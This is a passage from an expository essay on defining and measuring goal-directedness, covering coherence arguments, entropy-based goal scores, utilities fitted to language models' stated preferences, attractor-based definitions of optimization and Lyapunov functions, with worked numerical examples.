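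Completeness is the weakest assumption. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It may trade both for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. If it then trades the album for the egg alone, it has lost a dollar. But its preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent previously turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded away the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the policy blocks every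 money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices.

*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, casts doubt on the assumption about transitivity. Its Never Worse Principle says that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Any plausible decision theory that combines this principle with incomplete preferences violates transitivity, which exposes an agent to a money pump that the article treats as more serious than the one used to argue for completeness. This is a problem for Thornley's policy only if the agent follows the principle, and a trained system may not.

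In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacks it. The challenge is fair, but it concerns what developers are likely to build, so it can't establish the first premise, which was supposed to be a theorem.

Another reply is that an agent with Thornley's policy will look as if it had complete preferences. Once it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it behaves as if it ranked the album higher. This is true of any single run, but the ranking depends on the order of the offers. If the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, it can end up refusing to swap the album for the egg, but if it starts with the album and a dollar, it can end up refusing the reverse swap. A fixed ranking of the egg and the album is therefore not enough to predict what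 the agent will do, and we also need to know its history.

### Any behavior maximizes something

Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms may not have anything we would ordinarily call a goal. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that fits any agent whatsoever. Let h be the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action:

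U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 at every step, and no other behavior could get more. So a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly. (If a run can end early, the function should give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise the robot might do better by departing once to keep the run going.) The fact that a system maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't imply that it will gather resources or resist shutdown.

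Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is at least a pressure toward such behavior, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* combines both points.

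Training could supply such a pressure. If a training environment scores later outcomes, a policy of walking in circles gets a low score, and training will tend to remove it along with any peculiar utility function that would favor it. This gives good reason to expect trained agents to care about outcomes. But the argument then needs an extra premise about how people train AI systems, which Shah never denied.

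A utility description is testable only if it rules out some behavior. One way to ensure this is to let utility depend only on outcomes. Suppose an agent keeps walking around a ring of squares, although it could stand still at any time. If utility can depend on the agent's actions, some utility function fits this behavior. But if utility depends only on which square the agent occupies, added up over time, the agent would do better to stay on the best square than to keep walking. It can then be a maximizer only if all the squares in the ring are equally good, in which case it should stop once we add a small penalty for each step.

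Another useful restriction is simplicity. If four moves are possible on each of the 64 squares of Dash's grid, a table of an agent's moves for all 64 exits takes 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 bits. Shah's utility function for that agent is the same table in a different form. "It wants whichever exit it receives" is far shorter, and it makes predictions about exits that nobody has tried yet. (Some of them are wrong, as Dash found, but a description that can't be wrong isn't much use.)

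We can also restrict the beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents whose utility function we know. If such an agent acts optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, we can almost always infer from its choices a causal model of everything that affects its utility. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one can work. Suppose the experimenter varies the chance of condition 1, and the agent switches to treatment 1 when that chance reaches 40 percent. At that point the agent must value the two treatments equally, so 0.4 times the cure rate of treatment 1 equals 0.6 times the cure rate of treatment 2. The agent therefore acts as if treatment 1 is one and a half times as effective in condition 1 as treatment 2 is in condition 2.

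Researchers can apply the same idea to a language model by changing its beliefs about its grader. Under tighter restrictions, engineers can use a controller's actions to reconstruct the function it minimizes.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how well a utility function describes an agent. The measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the agent's behavior by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

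Agents make mistakes, so the prediction has to allow for different levels of competence. For a single decision, the model agent chooses each action a with probability

π_β(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

where EU is expected utility and the sum is over all the available actions. At β = 0 the model agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Among all the policies that reach a given expected utility, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it is as random as possible. It therefore assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. If there are n actions, the score is

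MEG = the maximum over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the agent actually does. For a longer task, we add up the terms for all the decisions, and each choice also takes account of later ones.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 90 percent of the time. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best value of β is ln 3, or about 1.1, because it makes the predicted probability of going toward the cheese exactly 0.9. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural).

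A larger β that predicted the right direction with 99 percent probability would score only 0.22, because it would give the mouse's mistakes a probability of just 1 percent. A mouse that goes the right way 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, one that is always right scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that goes the *wrong* way 90 percent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding cheese so reliably is no more accidental than finding it, though they mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score.

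When we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of functions for the one that scores highest. If the class includes functions of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that exclude the actions. For the same reason, they think there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

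One test of the measure used a small grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. When the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four along each edge, an optimal agent's score for that goal fell, because many other policies would also have done well. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed toward those squares in particular.

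Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their maze without cheese that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would count as directed toward anything it can't influence. This fails as a criticism of the score, because if no action affects the utility, the model agent chooses at random for every β and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in that maze. That's true, so the maze can't be used to test for an interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of evidence, so a zero isn't proof that the mouse has no goal.

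Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Here too, the score is 0 if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, but it can be positive if the utility also depends on when the mouse arrives. As they say, the score therefore depends on how the researcher models the situation. However, the researcher can state the model before running the test.

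The objection about granularity is better. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and if the tests never separate these goals, the score can't distinguish them. This problem arises in practice. For the maze agents that turned out to head for the corner, "cheese" and "corner" would have scored the same in training.

Varying the tests can help show which of two goals describes a system better. Suppose half the trials use cheddar and half use brie, and the mouse goes toward cheddar 90 percent of the time but toward brie only half the time. It goes toward the cheese in 70 percent of all trials, so the goal "any cheese" scores 0.08. For the goal "cheddar", the cheddar trials score 0.37 and the brie trials 0, for an average of 0.18, so the narrower goal is the better description. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but a map of attractors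 has the same limitation.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last example has two mice that respond to each other. MacDermott and colleagues' method treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, Rajcic and Søgaard argue, the causal model contains loops, and the usual remedy of solving for an equilibrium becomes exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. We can avoid the loops by drawing the mice's moves as separate events, since one mouse's move can only affect the other's next move. We can also score one mouse while holding the other's policy fixed, but that score may be a poor guide once the other mouse adapts. This is a serious limitation for AI agents that deal with people and with each other.

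MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the situations the agent actually gets into. This may be the biggest problem for anyone who wants to predict behavior in new conditions. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first step leads them to spend their time in different situations.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer, "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times. Because there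 are 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on the ones that seemed most informative.

Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome x a bell curve of utilities with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two means differ by 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84 percent of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69 percent of the time when both are 2.

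Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 percent. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

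This is real evidence for a utility description, because the models could easily have failed these tests. But it describes only the models' stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions that were a little closer to behavior, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time. The fitted utilities failed to predict the other answers, and even these questions were about imaginary choices.

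A modest error in the fitted utilities can change some of the results a lot. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries' curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. With a = 1, a Δb of 2.3 gives a rate of about ten to one, but half that difference gives about three to one.

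In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues documented that language models are sensitive to features of a prompt unrelated to its meaning. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether this sensitivity affected the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question inside a long software task. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

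Even when two wordings produce highly correlated utilities, they can often disagree about close calls. Almost any sensible method will rank the extremes correctly when the list runs from kayaks to asteroids. If the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the utilities from two wordings will have a correlation of about 0.92. But for two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.2, the wordings will disagree about which is better about 43 percent of the time.

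For example, the order of the options can affect a model's answer. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for, although this was rarer in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this tendency as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o said "A" in both orders, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Treating answers that depend on order as ties also made the fitted utilities more accurate for most choices.

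But these answers would fit a preferential gap just as well. We would need smaller steps in the dollar amount to tell the two apart. If GPT-4o starts to choose the money consistently at $3,100, it was indifferent at $3,000. If it keeps answering "A" in both orders from $2,000 to $6,000, then adding thousands of dollars doesn't break the tie, and its preferences are incomplete in Thornley's sense. Averaging over the two orders hides this difference because it turns both patterns into ties.

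### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can fail because it lacks the ability to reach a goal or because it doesn't put its abilities to use. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two. A mouse with a weak sense of smell that does its best and finds the cheese 60 percent of the time scores only 0.02 nats. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

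GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

An agent that makes full use of its abilities, like that mouse, scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 percent. A random pair averages 15 centimeters. The researchers estimated the best result a model could achieve by testing each of its abilities separately, such as estimating heights, and then simulating an agent that used all of them fully. Suppose this estimate is 17.2 centimeters when the model chooses from five blocks. If its towers average 16.1 centimeters, its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5.

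They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025, and most fell short of full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Long inputs didn't explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but results remained well below what the model's abilities allowed.

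The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about a model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the method requires a task that divides into parts and a model that understands how the parts fit together. A low score also doesn't show whether a model repeats the same mistake or makes a different one on each attempt, which is the subject of error-incoherence.

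These results may well be explained by a utility function that includes a penalty for effort, since developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and to finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. But the penalty has to be estimated from results other than the ones it explains. We would have some evidence for the utility description if we measured the penalty in the height-estimation task and it then predicted how many measurements a model takes in the larger tasks, but not if we had to choose a new penalty for each task.

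The models in that study are now old. According to Levine, by May 2026 the best AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. Completing such a task requires a good deal of persistence, but the figure reflects both ability and the willingness to use it, so it can't replace Everitt and colleagues' score.

More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model agent's internals as well as its behavior. It tested the agent with controlled changes to its environment and with tasks that had more than one goal. The agent coped well when the changes left a task equally difficult, and when it had to reach one goal in order to reach another. We would expect this if the agent simply wants the goal it receives. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also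 affected its behavior, which that description doesn't predict.

A utility description could explain the cues' effect by saying either that the agent mistakes them for the goal or that it has some desire for things that look like goals. The agent's actions alone may not show which explanation is right. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple models used to predict a particular piece of information from a network's activations, to find out whether information about the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned. Similar probes could help decide between the two explanations, for instance by showing whether the agent's activations represent the goal as being where the misleading cue is.

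Everitt and colleagues also included a test that doesn't depend on utilities. A model has to build a tower out of 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height, and the model can either give up or start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild. In this test, the evidence of a goal is that the agent returns to what it was doing after a disturbance.

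## Goals defined as states a system returns to

When a model rebuilds a fallen tower, we can suspect that it has a goal without fitting a utility function to its choices. Some theorists have gone further and defined a goal as whatever a system keeps heading for even after such setbacks. The idea grew out of work during the Second World War by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which helped to found cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

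### Purpose as the correction of errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful by this definition, but a clock is not, because its hands don't move toward any final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which its distance off course controls its steering and the steering reduces that distance.

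A purpose of this kind doesn't guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's purpose is to bring the glass to the lips, but that state is at best an unstable fixed point, so it isn't an attractor.

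In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. If a needle strayed too far, a switch changed that unit's settings at random and kept changing them until the needles settled. Even when Ashby reversed a connection, so that a unit's corrections made its errors worse, the machine could find settings that kept the needles near the middle.

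Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would fit animals, organs and machines. This tradition relies on two properties, which Tugby sets out in *Teleology*. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances along the way. Nagel's version starts with a system in some state G and a change in one part that would, by itself, take the system out of G. If the other parts then change to bring it back, the system is directed toward G.

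Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 percent. Drinking a lot would raise that figure, but the kidneys then remove more water and the muscles release less. Nagel treated directedness as a matter of degree, depending on the range of changes a system can compensate for.

### Goals that are never reached

A definition based on what a system achieves has trouble accounting for goals the system never reaches. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. Getting out is surely its goal, but if nobody opens the door, the dog doesn't get out by any route, let alone by several. Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges, an example that Tugby (2024) discusses in *The property of goal-directedness*. If there is no mouse, the cat can't be getting feedback from it. *Goal Attributions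 in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) adds the case of a salmon whose home stream has dried up.

One repair is to define the goal by what the animal *would* do, so that the dog's goal is to get out if it would leave when someone opened the door. This definition fails if it is freezing outside and the dog would feel the cold and stay in the cave, because getting out is still its goal while it is pawing. Adding "provided its goal doesn't change" would make the definition circular. Tugby points out the same problem with electrical wires. A live wire is one that would pass a current if a conductor touched it, yet a wire can be live even if a device would cut the power at the first touch.

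This is a serious obstacle for Nagel, who hoped to replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms, but it matters much less for prediction. Electricians use the word "live" without difficulty, and a prediction about the dog can be good even if it has exceptions. Trained networks are also easier to study than dogs, because researchers can restart a network from the same state, open the door in some runs but not others, and count how often the network leaves.

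Scheffler also raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat would go after a bowl of cream too if one appeared, so we can't tell from a list of the things it would pursue what it is crouching for. Work on rats suggests a way to find out. As Okasha explains, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson considered a rat that has learned to press a lever for a reward, which the experimenter then makes unattractive. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing because it wanted the reward, whereas if it continues, it is acting from habit. We could test the cat similarly by putting it off cream to see whether it still crouches by the hole, and then putting it off mice.

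Okasha would rather look inside the system for a state that represents the goal. A thermostat's dial is a simple candidate, and since someone can set it to a temperature the heater will never reach, this proposal allows for unattainable goals. But it reopens the question of what counts as a representation, which divided Bechtel and van Gelder. Wimsatt observes in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that critics such as Scheffler were mainly attacking the assumption that one can treat the system as a black box. Researchers who study trained networks don't need that assumption, since they can read and change every activation.

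### Resting states that aren't goals

Many things return to a state without having it as a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, and a pendulum comes to rest again after a gust of wind. Both are plastic and persistent. Nagel himself and the philosopher Richard Taylor both raised this objection, and Nagel admitted that without some further condition, nearly every process would count as goal-directed.

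He also required the variables governing the system to be independent of each other. The marble fails this condition because the laws of motion make the restoring force depend on its displacement, whereas a Watt governor meets it because its arms, once unhitched, can be at any angle whatever the engine's speed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, answers this condition and several variants of it with unusual pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, which gives it a second independent variable. Another has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, which gives it two independent restoring forces. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Unhitching the arms doesn't distinguish the governor from the marble either, because we can also smash the marble's bowl, and then nothing will return the marble to its place.

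Bedau concludes that defining goals as states a system returns to leaves out value. A woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, but a marble can roll back to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anyone. If an animal used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's return would benefit the animal and so would be part of a goal-directed system.

That may be how people use the word "goal", but it doesn't help with prediction. As Bedau says, the marble rolls the same way whether or not an animal benefits. His proposal would also imply that the maze agent that ran to an empty corner had no goal, since nobody benefited. A more useful difference is that none of Bedau's pendulums can get around an obstacle, such as a peg in the bob's path.

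Nagel also asks whether the distinction always has an objective basis, in a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. He recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies were directed toward a goal, their natural place.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, doesn't try to exclude the marble. The essay defines an optimizing system by three conditions:

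- There is a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, from any of which the system tends to move toward a target set.
- The target set is small compared with the basin.
- The system keeps tending toward the same target set even if something disturbs it on the way.

A configuration here is an arrangement of the whole system, including whatever does the optimizing. If a team is building a house in a sealed chamber, the configuration includes the builders as well as the bricks. If someone removes a wall, the builders will put it back.

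Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate, x = 1, and uses gradient descent to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 percent of the remaining error. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 3, where the slope is 84, the next step takes the estimate to 2.916, and later steps bring it down to the same 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

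Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. With very small steps, the estimate would follow the equation dx/dt = rx − x³ with r = 2, but four times as fast. The program therefore has a second attractor at −√2, and an estimate of exactly 0 stays at 0. Large estimates also overshoot. If someone changes the estimate to 20, the next two values are about −11.8 and −5.3, and the program ends up at −1.41421. If someone changes it to 25, the estimate grows in magnitude at every step until the program fails. The program still converges to √2 from practically any positive number up to about 15.8, which is a broad basin for a target of one number.

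Flint then compares optimizing systems in three respects. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to a different part of the road, but not if someone scrambles critical parts of its memory.

Duality is how clearly we can separate what does the optimizing from what it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, and such a system tends to reach its target state despite changes to the vase, but not despite changes to the robot. A tree isn't dualistic, because we can't separate a part that does the growing from a part that is grown. Flint uses this idea to answer the researcher Daniel Filan, who asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since people can't make money without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an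 optimizing system, and that we shouldn't expect to find one part of it that is *the* optimizer.

Flint counts a system as retargetable only if a microscopic change can switch its target. If we change the 2 in the program's slope formula to a 3, the program finds the square root of 3 just as reliably. Changing a few memory cells may be enough to make a robot take the vase somewhere else. A tree is not retargetable, because we would have to edit the genes in all its cells to give it leaves of a different shape.

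### The definition on hard cases

A ball in a valley meets all three conditions. The valley is the basin, the bottom is the target, and the ball gets there even if someone pushes it on the way. If the conditions are meant to identify things that have goals, they give the wrong answer for the ball. Flint replies that the ball optimizes only weakly, because few kinds of disturbance leave its tendency to reach the bottom intact, and reshaping it into a cube, for example, would stop it from rolling there.

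If we add a robot whose job is to make sure that the ball reaches the bottom, the basin and the target stay the same, and the ball rolls down as before as long as nothing goes wrong. But if we put up a barrier, the robot lifts the ball over it. The definition gives the right answer here, and its condition about disturbance separates the two systems. The robot also adds new weaknesses, since flipping one bit of its code might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley.

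A tree also qualifies. Its target set includes every shape it could have at full size, which is a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. If we cut off a branch, the tree grows toward a different member of that set, and if we cut it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. So it can meet the condition about disturbance without returning to any particular state. Counting a tree as optimizing seems right, provided that we don't take "optimizing" to imply intentions.

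The bottle cap is another of Filan's puzzles. A cap confines water to a much smaller space than it could otherwise occupy, so the cap would be an optimizer under some definitions. It isn't one under Flint's definition, because water that gets out doesn't go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target (all the water inside).

Flint also denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a disturbance. Take a satellite in a circular orbit 7,000 kilometers from the center of the Earth, and increase its speed by 1 percent. It moves to an oval orbit whose far point is about 290 kilometers further out, and it stays there. (Elsewhere in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a cycle that attracts nearby states. That must be a slip.)

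Rising entropy is harder to exclude. Any sealed system eventually becomes uniform, wherever it started and whatever disturbed it on the way. Similarly, every animal eventually dies. Flint answers that nearly all possible arrangements of the system's atoms are already uniform, so the target isn't small. The same reasoning applies to death, since far more of the possible arrangements of an animal's atoms are dead than alive.

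We can check the argument with 100 coins that all start as heads. Every second, we turn over one coin at random. After several minutes, the number of heads will be between 40 and 60 about 96 percent of the time, and it will return to that range even if someone turns all the coins back to heads. But about 96 percent of all possible arrangements have between 40 and 60 heads, so that range isn't a small target.

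Entropy creates a second difficulty, because the tree and the robot will decay too. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only what a system tends toward up to some time T.

### What the definition leaves open

The coins also show that "small" has no meaning without a measure, which is a rule for how much each set of states counts. If we describe the coins only by the number of heads, there are 101 possible states, and the target covers 21 of them. The target is now fairly small, so the coins look like a weak optimizing system, although they behave exactly as before. Flint counts arrangements of atoms, which is a natural choice in physics. There is no equally natural choice for passages of text, so even if chatbots' conversations keep drifting toward the same topics, whether those topics form a small target depends on the measure we choose.

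In a review of Flint's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that the definition adds nothing to the ordinary notion of an attractor. She argues that the third condition is redundant because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. This holds for a single disturbance but not for repeated ones. For example, a state that follows dx/dt = −x returns to 0 from anywhere, but if something pushes it up by 1 every second, it ends up moving between about 0.6 and 1.6 instead of returning to 0.

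Kosoy is right that simple attractors count as optimizers too easily if the aim is to identify dangerous AI. Bacteria and runaway global warming would both qualify, and they call for very different remedies. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind. This is a reasonable use of "optimizer", but it means that meeting Flint's definition isn't enough to show that a system has a goal.

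Kosoy thinks Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The definition doesn't mention what a system believes or how it finds out more, and this can lead to wrong predictions. For example, Levine's delivery drone has a map that mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone will reach the highway from all over town despite the wind, so the highway is its target by Flint's definition. But if someone corrects the map, the drone will take the pizza to the customer. The definition counts this as retargeting, even though the drone's goal didn't change.

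The definition also excludes any system that produces its answer in a single step. Flint gives the example of a network that identifies faces in one forward pass. A language model's forward pass is excluded for the same reason, so the model can count as an optimizing system only together with the text or surroundings it changes.

### Three tests for a goal

These arguments suggest three experiments for studying a trained network. The first is to move the network or its surroundings away from the supposed goal and see whether it heads back. A satellite fails this test, but a marble passes, so passing is not enough to show that a network has a goal.

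The next experiment is to block the usual route while leaving another open. The robot in the valley passes this test by lifting the ball over the barrier. The new route should be one the network didn't practice in training, and trying several kinds of obstacle helps. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan them. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see. An observer who had tried only one kind of obstacle could easily have missed this rule.

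The last experiment is to make a small change, either inside the network or in its instructions, and test whether the network now uses the same skills to reach a different target. As a control, the experimenter should change the network's apparent goal and its apparent beliefs in separate trials, because the drone example shows that either change can alter where the system ends up.

| System | Returns after a disturbance | Finds a new route when blocked | Retargetable by a small change |
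|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | No | Yes |
| Square-root program | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tree | Yes | To some extent | Hardly |
| Ball with a robot guarding it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dash's grid agent, the one that reaches its exit from every starting square, passes the first test. It would fail the second, at least for a new wall directly in its path, because it has no memory and would keep choosing the same step after bumping into the wall. It also does badly on the third test, since moving the exit by one square left it trapped from most starting squares. So its exit is an attractor with a very large basin, but the agent behaves more like the marble than like the robot.

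## When one description can be translated into the other

A marble rolling into a bowl of thick syrup gets lower at every moment, so we can predict where it will stop by treating lower height as its goal. Theorists have worked out more serious translations in both directions. Some construct something like a utility function from a system's dynamics, while others derive an equation of motion from beliefs and utilities.

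### Lyapunov functions

The marble's height is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory toward an attractor and is lowest there. Engineers look for such functions because finding one proves that a state is stable, even if nobody can solve the equation of motion.

For the attractor at 2 in dx/dt = 4x − x³, one Lyapunov function is

V(x) = (x² − 4)²/4

V is zero at x = 2 and larger at every other positive x. Its slope is x³ − 4x, the negative of x's rate of change, so V changes at a rate of −(4x − x³)². At x = 1, for example, x rises at a rate of 3 and V falls at a rate of 9. Since V falls whenever x is moving, x approaches 2 from any positive starting point. The loss plays the same role in gradient descent if the steps are small enough.

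If we treat −V as a utility function, the system always moves toward states with higher utility. But a utility function also has to rank lotteries, and the system's motion doesn't determine that ranking. Take the simpler system dx/dt = −x, which approaches 0 from any start. Both |x| and x² fall along all its trajectories, so the negative of either could serve as the utility function. Suppose the choice is between being at x = 2 for certain and a coin flip between x = 0 and x = 3. The flip has an average |x| of 1.5, which is better than 2, but an average x² of 4.5, which is worse than 4, so the two functions give opposite rankings.

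Even the ranking of certain outcomes is partly arbitrary. We could use x² for positive states and 5x² for negative ones, which would make −1 worse than 2. No trajectory crosses zero, so the dynamics don't determine how to compare states on opposite sides of it.

A Lyapunov function doesn't involve beliefs either. A marble stuck behind a peg stays there no matter how low the ground is on the other side, because only the forces currently acting on it affect its motion. The translation keeps the direction in which a system moves but loses probabilities and trade-offs.

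### Finding a cost that a controller minimizes

We can get closer to a real utility function when a system has a controller that could have acted differently. In optimal control, an engineer chooses a cost function and looks for the control law that minimizes it. Inverse optimal control reverses this by starting with a control law and finding a cost function that it minimizes. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) explains that finding the best law for a given cost function is practically impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few state variables, so it can be easier to work backward.

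Suppose that a state x drifts away from 0 unless a control u pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx

The state then follows dx/dt = (1 − k)x, which is stable whenever k is greater than 1. Let the cost be the total of qx² + ru² over all future time, where q is the penalty for being away from 0 and r is the penalty for effort. Starting from x = 1, the state is e^(−(k−1)t), and the total cost is

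(q + rk²) / (2(k − 1))

This cost is lowest when q/r = k² − 2k. The system with k = 3 is therefore optimal for q/r = 3. If r is 1 and q is 3, the total cost is 3 with k = 3, 3.5 with k = 2 and about 3.17 with k = 4.

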